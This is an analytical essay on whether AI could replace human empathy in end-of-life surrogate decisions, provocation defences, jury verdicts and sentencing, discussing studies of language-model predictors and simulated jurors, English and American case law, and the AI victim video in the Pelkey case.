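*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives more direct grounds for doubt. In its experiment, showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's later decisions. A small conventional program trained on the same 20 examples was 82% accurate when people had to choose one patient, and 76% accurate when they could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained useful information, but the language models did not learn it from their instructions. Fine-tuning, which Earp and colleagues propose, might do better. However, the decisions were about strangers, and people may be less consistent when deciding about their own deaths.

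Models can predict people's choices quite well without knowing anything about the individual. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in things like income and lifespan. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model had only general knowledge, so this result supports the original survey-based predictor more than the personalised one.

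Earp and colleagues cite simulations of 1,052 people, each based on a two-hour interview, as evidence that personal data can help. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as consistently as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues remark that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. That is true, but the simulations' 85% is a percentage of people's own consistency, not of their answers. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, a simulation at 85% of that level matches 68% of their answers, the same as the surrogates' average.

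A model that can predict a patient's preferences may also fail to act on them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether four language models changed their medical recommendations when a patient stated her values. The models acknowledged her values every time, but scored only 0.13 to 0.27 on the study's measure of how much their recommendations changed in response. The experiment used very few cases, none specifically about life support. Still, a family that read a warm acknowledgement of their mother's wishes might reasonably assume that the advice below it reflected those wishes.

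Hospitals are only starting to explore whether AI can help decide when to withdraw life support. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, that was still in its conceptual phase. The eventual goal was to predict patients' wishes correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is no better than the average relative does.

### One hundred patients

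Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients are unconscious on ventilators. If they could speak, 60 would ask to stay on the ventilator and 40 would ask to be taken off. Each patient's closest relative predicts what the patient would want, and so does a statistical predictor. The relatives are right about 70 patients, and so is the predictor.

| Invented example | Relatives | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
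| Right about the patient's wish | 70 | 70 |
| Would continue when the patient wanted to stop | 22 | 10 |
| Would stop when the patient wanted to continue | 8 | 20 |

The predictor and the relatives would each go against 30 patients' wishes. Following the predictor would end the lives of 20 people who wanted to live and keep 10 on machines they would have refused, while following the relatives would end the lives of 8 and keep 22 on machines. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so preferring the predictor or the relatives requires a value judgment about which kind is worse.

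In 2007 the magazine First Things criticised an early formula for predicting patients' wishes that was right about 78% of the time. It objected that 22 patients in 100 would still have their wishes violated. Surrogates who are right 68% of the time would violate the wishes of 32, so the objection seems to favour the formula. (According to the news report the magazine quoted, the formula was only as accurate as loved ones, so the ten-point gap may not be a fair comparison.) But the magazine also argued that when nobody knows what the patient would want, doctors should give life the benefit of the doubt. On that view, which patients a method gets wrong matters much more than how many.

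A hospital could also use both the relatives and the predictor when they are equally accurate. If their mistakes in the example were unrelated, they would agree about roughly 56 patients and be right about 48 of them, or 86%. They would disagree about the other 44, and each would be right in about half of those cases. A hospital could treat disagreement as a reason to slow down, look for old letters, or ask someone else who knew the patient.

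Asking several people works in a similar way. If three relatives are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. In practice their mistakes are bound to be related. If three children all misunderstood the same remark, their agreement adds no evidence. Laws that rank surrogates give the decision to the person at the top, who may ignore the rest, whereas the English duty to consult includes anyone with an interest in the patient's welfare. Kerr and Gruben describe a "circle of support", in which relatives and friends who know a person's history help her make her own decisions. It is meant for people who can still take part, but such a group would also be well placed to describe her once she no longer can. A language model could perhaps help by taking each person's account separately and showing where they conflict, without having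 to predict anything.

### Objections and replies

The complaint that predictors treat patients as statistics has some force against the survey-based version. A Catholic widow of 80 who has lost her faith should not have her treatment decided by what Catholic widows of 80 tend to want. The personalised version is meant to avoid this problem, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that it is unnecessary when there is clear evidence of the patient's wishes and unhelpful when there isn't. Earp and colleagues imagine a model citing a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Once somebody has found that email, the family can read it themselves. Without anything like it, the model has to extrapolate from whatever else John wrote or fall back on what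 people in general say. Nobody at a bedside has time to read 30 years of email, but that is a good reason to build a search tool and a weaker reason to use a prediction.

Predictions based on past patients can also perpetuate injustice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those patients' records may repeat the pattern, and may count some patients' fear of neglect as a preference for treatment. A doctor who had earned their trust could have eased that fear.

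Starke and Jox object that respecting someone means understanding the reasons behind her choice, which takes a shared history that no model has. Earp and colleagues reply that if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing this helps even if nobody knows why he would refuse. They add that a model can offer reasons for people to check. A reason that cites John's email would be easy to check. A more general explanation would be harder, because a language model can write a plausible reason for either answer, and that reason may not be what produced the prediction.

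They also concede to another critic, Ben Schwan, that the model should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would have chosen. Doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug, for example, just because the patient had always refused needles out of a morbid fear. This is sensible, but it makes the predictor much harder to test. Researchers can compare a prediction with what people say they would choose, but somebody has to judge whether a choice came from fear and should not count, and two people who knew the patient well might disagree.

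Families may not want to give up the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea of a predictor, but many thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that the better a predictor works, the harder it will be to depart from it. If the law requires surrogates to choose what the patient would have wanted, and a machine's prediction is the best evidence of that, a son who thinks his mother should have another month may be unable to argue for it.

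Earp and colleagues answer that using the tool would be optional, unless the patient was known to want it, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. They also like a suggestion by their critics Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style to have the model draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. She could then correct it, which would remove most of the guesswork and leave her family with her own words.

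In England the son's position would be stronger, because what his mother would have wanted does not settle the matter. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions in best-interests decisions, as evidence of the patient's wishes and values. The five surrogates in the interview study who said they would not use a predictor explained that they had also decided according to what was best for the patient, which a prediction of the patient's choice would not have told them.

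## Provocation and loss of control in murder

Vos's four decisions include provocation, the old name of a defence that Parliament abolished in 2010 and replaced in England and Wales with *loss of control*. Both are partial defences, which means that a defendant who succeeds is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. A jury of lay people makes the decision and, unlike the judges and doctors in the last two examples, doesn't have to explain it.

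The defence exists because a judge must impose a life sentence for murder, which means killing unlawfully with intent to kill or to cause really serious harm. For centuries the sentence was death. Judges created provocation to soften that rule, and the Privy Council's *Attorney General for Jersey v. Holley* (2005) notes that they often described it as a concession to human frailty. Lord Hoffmann, in a passage that *Regina v Smith (Morgan James)* reproduces, traced the defence to "a world of Restoration gallantry", in which a man of honour answered an insult with instant violence. Jurors make allowances for someone who failed to control himself on the first account, but agree that he was right to be angry on the second. Only the first account has much to do with empathy as Vos seems to have meant it.

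### What jurors have to decide

The current rules are in sections 54 and 55 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. The judge first considers whether there is enough evidence for a jury, properly directed, to conclude that the defence might apply. If there is, the prosecution has to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors then work through three questions:

1. Did the defendant kill because he lost self-control? The loss need not have been sudden, but the defence fails if he acted in "a considered desire for revenge".
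2. Was there a *qualifying trigger*? He must have feared serious violence from the victim, against himself or another identified person, or reacted to something the victim or someone else did or said. Words and acts count only if the circumstances were extremely grave and gave him a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. The two triggers can also combine.
3. Might a person of his sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, have reacted in the same or a similar way in his circumstances?

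The Act rules out some triggers. A defendant can't rely on a threat or insult that he incited to give himself an excuse for violence, and jurors must disregard sexual infidelity.

Jurors need cognitive empathy to decide whether the defendant lost control and whether he was afraid, because these are facts about his state of mind. Whether his sense of being wronged was *justifiable* is a value judgment. A man may be sincerely outraged that his daughter chose her own husband, and jurors can understand exactly how he feels and still decide that nobody wronged him.

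The question about normal self-restraint is the strangest of the three, because it has jurors put themselves in the defendant's place but leave part of him out. Suppose a man lost his son in a fire that also scarred his own face, and a neighbour taunts him about both. Jurors should consider what that taunt would mean to somebody with his history. But suppose he also has a short temper because of an old head injury. The Act excludes circumstances that are relevant only to his general capacity for tolerance or self-restraint, so the jurors must imagine a bereaved, scarred man with an ordinary temper. (The head injury might support a separate defence, diminished responsibility, which depends on a recognised medical condition.)

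### How far jurors may enter the defendant's position

The courts took half a century to reach that compromise, and the judges disagreed sharply about it. In *Duffy* (1949), the Court of Criminal Appeal approved a direction defining provocation as conduct that would cause any reasonable person, and did cause the accused, to suffer "a sudden and temporary loss of self-control". Judges applied the reasonable person test literally. In *Bedder* (1954), an impotent 18-year-old had killed a prostitute who humiliated him after he tried and failed to have sex with her. The House of Lords upheld his murder conviction and death sentence. It held that jurors had to consider how the taunts would affect a man who was not impotent, a rule that came close to forbidding cognitive empathy.

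After Parliament changed the law in 1957 to let words alone count as provocation, it became very hard to defend ignoring the defendant's characteristics, since the force of an insult depends on who hears it. In *Camplin* (1978), a 15-year-old boy had killed a man with a chapati pan. He said the man had raped him and then laughed at him. The House of Lords held that jurors should imagine someone with the self-control of an ordinary person of the boy's age and sex, and with any of his other characteristics that affected how grave the provocation was to him. Lord Diplock said that expecting "old heads upon young shoulders" would be inconsistent with the law's compassion.

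Kiranjit Ahluwalia killed her husband in 1989 after years of cruel treatment. Her lawyers argued that the *Duffy* direction was wrong for women like her, whose anger and fear may build slowly. The Court of Appeal replied in 1992 that only Parliament could change that rule, according to The Independent's *Classic direction to jury on provocation defence upheld*. But it accepted that jurors could take lasting features of a defendant's mental state into account. It quashed her conviction on another ground, fresh evidence of diminished responsibility, and ordered a retrial. Weare (2017), in *R v Ahluwalia [1993]*, calls the case an overwhelmingly positive landmark for women, though she thinks stereotypes about abused women persist.

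Courts next disagreed over whether compassion should also lower the standard of self-control. Morgan Smith had severe clinical depression, which reduced his ability to control himself. In 2000 the House of Lords held by a bare majority that jurors could ask whether he had shown the self-control expected of someone in his situation. Five years later, nine judges of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Jersey, reconsidered the point in *Holley*. Dennis Holley, a chronic alcoholic, had killed his girlfriend with an axe after she told him that she had just had sex with another man and that he hadn't "got the guts". The majority held that if somebody taunts a man for being an alcoholic, jurors may consider his alcoholism in assessing how much the taunt hurt, but not in deciding how much self-control to expect of him. In the majority's view, Parliament had set one standard for everyone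 and had provided the defence of diminished responsibility for people with mental abnormalities.

Lord Bingham and Lord Hoffmann dissented, relying on a judge's remark from 1837 that the law will not demand more from "an imperfect creature than he can perform". This argument is powerful if the defence is meant to be merciful to the individual, but weaker if the defence also sets the standard of restraint people owe one another, because the people with the least self-control would then owe the least. The 2009 Act broadly follows the majority, although the Court of Appeal stressed in *R v Clinton, Parker and Evans* (2012) that the new defence is "self-contained" and its common law heritage irrelevant.

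Critics complained that the divided test required "mental gymnastics" of jurors, though the *Holley* majority thought this was exaggerated. The test might be easier to apply with a machine. A developer could have one model assess how grave the insult was, using everything known about the defendant, and have another apply the standard of self-restraint without any information about his temper. The developer could also withhold evidence of the sexual infidelity that jurors must try to ignore. But the legal scholar Jo Miles has pointed out that infidelity may be closely connected to triggers that do count. A model without that evidence might misinterpret the rest of the quarrel.

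Strict obedience would also have done harm in the past, when some defendants escaped hanging because jurors disregarded their instructions. According to the dissent in *Holley*, a Royal Commission found in the 1950s that juries sometimes returned manslaughter verdicts that the law could scarcely justify, occasionally with the judge's encouragement. Home secretaries commuted other sentences. Bingham and Hoffmann didn't think such evasion excused a bad rule, and they were surely right.

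### Other tests, and the current review

Some American states let jurors take more account of the defendant's point of view. Their test comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962, and covers people who kill under an extreme emotional disturbance for which there is a reasonable explanation or excuse. Jurors judge reasonableness from the viewpoint of a person in the defendant's situation, as he believed it to be. He need not show that the victim provoked him. The philosopher Victor Tadros has suggested that England might consider a general defence of this kind, which could cover, for example, fear caused by natural dangers.

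In English law, the defence still requires a loss of control, which fits some emotions better than others. The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) says that in 2006 the Commission, the official law reform body, wanted to drop the requirement because it favoured men's typical reactions. Women's reactions, the Commission said, are more likely to combine anger with fear, frustration and desperation. The government kept the requirement because it feared excusing cold-blooded killings. The loss of control no longer has to be sudden, but delay can still defeat the defence. In *Jewell* (2014), a man killed after several weeks of provocation, and the Court of Appeal agreed that twelve hours of cooling off made it inevitable that the judge would keep the defence from the jury.

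The Law Commission is now reviewing the whole law of homicide, and its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) provisionally proposes dividing murder into two degrees. Someone who meant to kill but had a partial defence would be guilty of "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter, and the judge could choose the sentence. Someone who intended only serious injury would be guilty of second-degree murder and could not use a partial defence, because that offence would no longer carry a mandatory life sentence. In those cases, the judge would presumably make any allowance for provocation at sentencing. Some academics would abolish the mandatory sentence altogether and leave all such questions to sentencing.

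The Law Commission is still reviewing this area of law. Its consultation on offences closed on 30 September 2026, and it expects to publish a paper on the defences in summer 2027 and its final report in 2028 (*Law of homicide*).

### JuryBench: do defendants' statements move a model?

The benchmark JuryBench is the closest thing to a test of language models as jurors. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, used GPT-5.4 to write 500 criminal cases in which the right verdict was open to argument. They cover about 400 possible charges under American law, from bribery to murder, so most don't involve provocation. In one, though, a woman killed her partner by stabbing him once during a late-night fight, after he had sent her threatening messages.

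Each case had two alternative defendants, one who fitted a stereotype and one who went against it, with the same events and evidence. GPT-5.4 also wrote a statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant, in which the defendant might plead justification, appeal to the jurors' emotions, express remorse or do all three. A practising lawyer reviewed the material and sent 67 cases back for rewriting.

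Wu then had 20 models each play 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views. Each juror chose a verdict from a list of charges, once with the defendant's statement and once without. Wu reports a total of 432,000 decisions, although 500 cases, two defendants, two conditions, 12 jurors and 20 models multiply to 480,000.

To compare verdicts, the lawyer gave every charge a severity score from 0, for not guilty, to 15, for the gravest crimes. The *statement effect* is the score without the statement minus the score with it, so a positive number means the statement helped the defendant. Suppose, using invented scores, that murder is 14 and manslaughter is 10. If the statement moves one juror from murder to manslaughter, the effect is +4. If it moves another from acquittal to manslaughter, the effect is -10. If eight other jurors don't change their verdicts, the average for all ten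 is -0.6. The average is negative because the lost acquittal changed the score more than the reduction from murder to manslaughter did.

Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statements made verdicts heavier on average. The average change on a 15-point scale ranged from 0.55 points lighter for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points heavier for Qwen3. These averages are small, but they include the verdicts that did not change. Gemini 3 Flash changed about a fifth of its verdicts, and those became about 2.7 points lighter on average.

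The jurors' written reasons suggest that statements backfired because some jurors treated remorse as an admission ("Though feeling regretful, he did admit") and others distrusted a polished speech. When Wu allowed the factors to interact, statements that combined emotional appeal with remorse were associated with lighter verdicts in 17 of the 20 models, but the association was statistically significant in only eight of those.

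The statement effect measures more than how models respond to emotion. The woman in the stabbing case says that her partner came at her with a bottle, which the case summary omits. A juror who believes her has learned a fact that matters to self-defence and, in England, to whether she feared serious violence. Wu also told the models to "especially consider" the statement when there was one. Some verdicts might have changed even without a statement, since language models don't always give the same answer twice and Wu reports no repeat runs on identical material.

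### Jurors who favour their own side

The juror's background mattered more consistently than the emotion or remorse in the statement. Wu scored every juror from -5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal), and every defendant by whether conservatives or liberals would be more likely to feel close to them. The *background fit* is the product of the two scores, so a juror at -4 has a fit of +12 with a defendant at -3 and a fit of -12 with a defendant at +3. In a substantial majority of the models, jurors responded significantly more favourably to the statement when the fit was better, and no model showed a significant effect in the other direction. One simulated juror wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant".

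Conservative jurors were also harsher than liberal ones, with or without a statement. In about 70% of the models, conservative jurors' verdicts changed more than liberal jurors' did after they heard a statement. Wu notes that studies of human jurors have found similar patterns.

The English test is meant to exclude this kind of sympathy. Jurors should ask how an ordinary person would have reacted in the defendant's circumstances, and whether they run a small business themselves is irrelevant to that question.

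Yet the models were partly following their instructions, which included the words "role background may affect your decision". Wu's sample profile of a liberal juror also describes her as likely to emphasise defendants' rights, so a model that favours defendants in that role is doing what it was asked to do. The result is a warning for anyone who uses models to imitate particular jurors, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that decides cases itself, because nobody would need to give such a machine a religion, a job and a political party.

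### Could a model stand in for the reasonable person?

Wu also had twelve Americans without legal training judge 25 of the more easily understood cases, first without the defendant's statement and then with it. The table compares their judgments with those of four of the models on the same cases.

| 25 cases | Average statement effect | Lighter verdict | Heavier verdict | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
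| People | -0.29 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | -0.29 | 14% | 16% | 70% |
| Grok-4.3 | -0.31 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.50 | 16% | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | -0.92 | 11% | 22% | 67% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the people almost exactly. This is striking, but with 20 models, one was quite likely to come close by chance. Wu also compares only averages, so the model and the people may have changed their judgments on different cases. The results also depend a good deal on the choice of cases. Grok-4.3 became more lenient after the statements over all 500 cases, with an average effect of +0.31, but harsher by the same amount on these 25.

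The people did resemble many of the models in their reasons. More emotional statements led them to give lighter verdicts, and more remorseful statements led them to give heavier ones. They most often explained a heavier verdict by treating remorse as evidence of guilt. Their politics were too close to the centre to show whether they favoured defendants like themselves.

A model that predicted ordinary people's verdicts perfectly would still not quite be applying the legal test. Hardly anyone kills, however badly someone has provoked them, so a literal forecast of how a normal person would react would nearly always be that the person would not kill. Bingham and Hoffmann made much the same complaint about the old reasonable man test. The Act avoids this problem only by asking whether such a person *might* have reacted in a similar way, and no set probability counts as "might".

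The standard is also partly moral. In *Camplin*, Lord Diplock described the self-control that everyone "is entitled to expect" of fellow citizens, which may be more than most people have. But he also thought the question suited jurors because they draw on their experience of how people behave. A model could provide some of that knowledge, perhaps more than twelve jurors have between them. Information about how people commonly respond to years of threats might help jurors who can't understand why a woman stayed, but they would still have to decide how much self-control to expect of her.

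Wu's simulated jurors never discussed a case together, and they read the statements instead of watching someone make them. These gaps are serious if the aim is to replace a jury, but they matter less to a lawyer rehearsing a case. Wu says some lawyers have begun to use simulated jurors to run mock trials and revise what the real jury will hear. A lawyer who sees simulated jurors treat remorse as a confession may advise a client not to express it, and the real jurors would then be judging someone who doesn't seem sorry.

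## Remorse, hardship and mercy at sentencing

Remorse can hurt a defendant before the verdict, because jurors may treat it as a confession. After a conviction, it can only help him, because his guilt is settled. The judge has to decide how much weight to give his remorse and whatever his lawyer says about his children, losses and past. This is the emotional mitigation in Vos's fourth example. The judge then sets a numerical sentence and has to give reasons for it.

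### How a judge builds a sentence

In England and Wales, an official body called the Sentencing Council writes guidelines for most common offences. Judges must follow them unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Council's *General guideline* (2019) covers offences that have no guideline of their own and supplements the guidelines for those that do.

The judge first decides how blameworthy the offender was and how much harm he caused. This puts the offence in a category, which has a starting point and a range. The judge moves up from the starting point for aggravating factors, such as previous convictions, and down for mitigating ones. If the offender pleaded guilty, the judge then takes off up to a third, depending on how early he did so. This reduction rewards him for sparing everyone a trial, and is the same whether or not he feels remorse.

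Courts consider emotional mitigation mainly at the step before they take the plea into account. According to the Sentencing Council's *M3A Remorse* (2019, revised 2024), the court must be satisfied that the offender is "genuinely remorseful" before it reduces the sentence, and simply saying sorry may not be enough. Lack of remorse should never make a sentence longer.

An offender's children matter most when the judge is undecided between prison and a community sentence. Under the Sentencing Council's *M14A Sole carer* (2019), the judge should not imprison the offender in such a case if the effect on dependants would make prison disproportionate. If a prison sentence is unavoidable, the effect on them can still be a reason to shorten or suspend it.

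The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments, response to consultation* (2024) introduced a mitigating factor for a difficult or deprived background, which gave judges a clearer basis for considering abuse and bereavement. The factor includes early experience of loss, neglect or abuse. The judge can consider whether that history makes the offender less responsible and whether it makes the punishment harder to bear.

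Deciding whether an offender is sorry takes cognitive empathy, because it is a question of fact about his state of mind. The judge must also predict what prison would do to the offender's daughter, and then make a value judgment about how much that should count against the victim's claim to a proper punishment. Mercy goes beyond the rules, but the guidelines require the judge to consider the daughter, so none of this is quite mercy. The guidelines have turned much of what people call a judge's mercy into a step in a procedure.

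### One sentence, with and without remorse

Suppose an unlicensed driver causes a crash that kills a cyclist. He has previous driving convictions, looks after his young son alone, and pleaded guilty at the first opportunity. The Sentencing Council's *Causing death by driving* guideline for unlicensed and uninsured drivers has three levels of culpability, and the highest has a starting point of one year in prison and a range of 36 weeks to two years. In the table, the starting point comes from the guideline and the plea reduction is the usual third, but the other adjustments are invented because the guideline does not give a number of months for each factor.

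| Months in prison | Judge doubts the remorse | Judge believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 12 |
| Previous convictions | +9 | +9 |
| Sole care of his son | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| Remorse | 0 | -3 |
| Sentence before the plea | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Guilty plea | -6.5 | -5.5 |
| Final sentence | 13 | 11 |

The difference of two months matters a great deal under the Sentencing Act 2026. The Sentencing Council explains that, for anyone convicted on or after 22 March 2026, courts should presume that a prison sentence of 12 months or less will be suspended. An offender with a suspended sentence stays out of prison unless he breaks the conditions or offends again. *Sentencing after the Sentencing Act 2026*, a guide from the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, notes that the presumption excludes a few groups, and that for everyone else a judge can depart from it only in exceptional circumstances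 relating to the offence or the offender.

So if the judge believes him, the man will normally go home to his son. If the judge doubts him, he loses that protection, and the rule that lack of remorse never aggravates a sentence would do little to help him. The Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026 and when* explains that the Act also lets courts suspend sentences of up to three years, so he may still avoid prison, but that is at the judge's discretion.

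For a more serious offence, the same three months might change an eight-year sentence by a few per cent. Remorse matters most in borderline cases, which are often decided in short hearings in busy courts.

### The right to be an individual, and to speak

The US Constitution requires that sentencers be able to consider individual circumstances in death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car while other men robbed a shop and one of them shot the cashier. He said an accomplice had forced him to come by hitting him and threatening to kill him. North Carolina's law allowed none of this to affect his sentence. The lead opinion objected that such a law treats people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass", and said the sentencer must be able to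 consider "compassionate or mitigating factors".

In *Woodson*, the court rejected a rule that ignored the individual, which does not make the case a precedent against sentencing by machine. Legislators wrote that rule, and human judges and juries applied it. A language model that read Woodson's whole life story would use far more information about him than North Carolina's law allowed. The opinion does seem to assume that somebody in the process is capable of compassion, but the court didn't have to decide whether that person must feel it. The court also described individual sentencing outside capital cases as enlightened policy that the constitution does not generally require.

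A defendant in an American federal court also has a right of *allocution*, which means the judge must address him personally and let him speak before passing sentence. In *Green v. United States* (1961), Justice Frankfurter wrote that even the best lawyer may not be able to speak for a defendant as he might "with halting eloquence, speak for himself".

In his *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, Chief Justice John Roberts used allocution, the defendant's statement at sentencing, to explain why machines cannot fully replace judges. He wrote that judges measure a defendant's sincerity as he speaks, and that much can depend on "a shaking hand, a quivering voice", a bead of sweat or a brief break in eye contact. He added that most people still trust humans more than machines to draw the right conclusions from such signs. This is more specific than anything Vos said about empathy.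 If the argument is that judges should do this because they can read sincerity, it depends on whether they can, which can be tested.

### How well judges read remorse

In her *Annual Borderlands Lecture* (2017), the High Court judge Bobbie Cheema-Grubb said that sentencing needs "a dispassionate understanding of human beings", and that a judge has to tell true remorse from mere regret. That is a good description of cognitive empathy without much affective empathy.

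The Sentencing Council has been more confident. Burton Copeland's *How can an admission or apology assist?* quotes the Council describing remorse as something "that sentencers are adept at assessing". As evidence, the Council cited interviews in which judges often used phrases such as "genuine remorse" and "true remorse". This shows that judges try to distinguish real remorse from pretence, but not that they succeed. They seldom find out later whether an offender's remorse was real.

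The legal scholar Susan Bandes reviewed the research in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016) and found no evidence that anyone can accurately evaluate remorse in a courtroom. She did find evidence that race and other improper factors interfere. Judges also disagree about what to look for. When Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues interviewed Connecticut judges for *So You're Sorry?* (2014), some saw remorse in behaviour that others took as a sign of its absence. A defendant whose culture taught him to lower his eyes before authority may be showing respect, but a judge following Roberts's list would suspect him of hiding something.

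Two staff members at Revolving Doors, a charity that works with people who have been through the criminal justice system, give a similar warning in *Remorse*. They have watched many defendants, some sobbing and others standing with their hands in their pockets. They write that they learned nothing from either behaviour about how the person felt about the offence, since people also cry from self-pity and may seem detached because of their mental state.

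The Sentencing Council's guidance now warns that nervousness, mental disorder or a poor understanding of the system may affect how an offender behaves or expresses himself in court. The earlier version, *M3 Remorse* (2019), said more bluntly that demeanour "could be misleading".

Research on lying suggests how often judges might misjudge remorse. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments with more than 24,000 participants in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). People who had only the speaker's words and behaviour to go on correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, an average of 54%. Suppose judges did equally well with 1,000 offenders, half of them sorry and half pretending. They would believe 305 of the sorry ones and 265 of the pretenders. Nearly half the reductions for remorse would go to people who felt none, and 195 people who were sorry would get no reduction.

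Real judges probably do better than that, because they have the case file and often a probation officer's report, whereas most of the experiments involved strangers telling fairly unimportant lies. But remorse is harder to identify than a lie, because an offender may believe he is sorry for the victim when he is mostly sorry for himself.

One remedy is to rely less on demeanour. In Law360 Canada's *The true meaning of remorse*, a writer who has sat as a judge says he rarely believed offenders who said they wished they could undo what they had done. He looked instead at whether they had helped the victim, confessed straight away, paid for the damage or sought counselling before a court ordered it. These acts are better evidence than tears, but they are imperfect, because a rich offender can pay compensation more easily than a poor one and a good lawyer will suggest counselling early.

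If judges read demeanour badly, Roberts's argument is much weaker as a claim about accuracy, but a machine wouldn't necessarily do better. Training a model to recognise remorse would require many recordings of offenders, each reliably labelled as sincere or insincere, and no such labels exist. Labels based on judges' findings would repeat their mistakes about people who avoid eye contact. Later convictions would also be a poor substitute, since someone can be sincerely sorry and still go back to heroin.

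A language model could, however, go through a file and list what an offender had done since the offence, with dates. This takes no skill at reading faces, and it would help a judge who wanted to assess remorse by acts. The judge would still need cognitive empathy to work out why the offender did those things, but of a kind that depends more on knowing the offender's story than on observing demeanour.

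### The Pelkey video

Judges can also misdirect their empathy towards victims, as an appeal court found in a recent Arizona case. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road rage confrontation at a traffic light in 2021. A jury convicted him, but he got a new trial because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter, and Judge Todd Lang sentenced him on 1 May 2025. Martinson (2025) reports in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that nearly 50 people had sent written statements about Pelkey and ten spoke in court.

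Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother spoke to the court in an imitation of his voice. The video began by identifying the likeness as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", and included real footage of him. The likeness told Horcasitas that he and Pelkey could have been friends in another life, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness. Wales had written the words herself after struggling with her own statement. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she meant to influence the judge, and asked whether anyone leaves a film complaining that it was too emotional.

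Lang said he "loved that AI", called it genuine and praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He told the family that although they had demanded the maximum, he "didn't hear him [Pelkey] asking for the maximum sentence". He then imposed ten and a half years, the maximum available because the prosecution had alleged no aggravating factors. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

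Horcasitas appealed, and on 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld his conviction but threw out the sentence. Because his lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing, Horcasitas had to show a fundamental error. The prosecution argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and the video reflected what she believed he would have said. It was also consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read out in court.

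The judges rejected this. They compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which an earlier court had allowed. The photographs showed a real event, whereas the video presented what Wales imagined as if Pelkey were saying it. The judges said that the video erased "the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice, and that no disclaimer could cure the error. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the court could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but found that Lang had relied on it and that the hearing was therefore fundamentally unfair.

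It is odd that a message of forgiveness should have harmed the man being forgiven. Perhaps it made Pelkey so likeable that his death seemed a greater loss, or perhaps Lang would have given ten and a half years anyway. Wales says Lang spoke for about half an hour and that people have judged him on a soundbite.

Lang does not seem to have been fooled by the avatar. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that they had allowed Pelkey to speak from his heart "as you saw it". He knew who had written the script, but he treated the forgiveness as evidence of Pelkey's character. Knowing that a face is artificial may do little to stop a person from responding to it. If so, a rule that only humans may pass sentence does not ensure that the judge's empathy goes to a real person.

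The ruling is narrow. The real footage was acceptable, and Wales says she is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing. The same judge will preside over that hearing, which had no date as of early October 2026.

### Systems that recommend a sentence

Chinese sentencing rules quantify a victim's forgiveness. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidelines for common crimes, judges set a baseline sentence and then adjust it by percentages. Surrendering to the police can reduce the sentence by up to 40%, as can compensating the victim and obtaining forgiveness. Forgiveness without compensation can reduce it by up to 20%, which is up to a year off a five-year baseline. The judge can usually change the adjusted sentence by up to a further 20% in view of the whole case.

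Rules like these are easy to automate. Courts in Hainan, China, for example, have used software that extracts the relevant facts from case files and calculates a recommended sentence. Other Chinese systems look for similar cases and alert judges whose sentences are out of line with them. A judge still passes the sentence, but a busy judge may be inclined to accept the recommendation.

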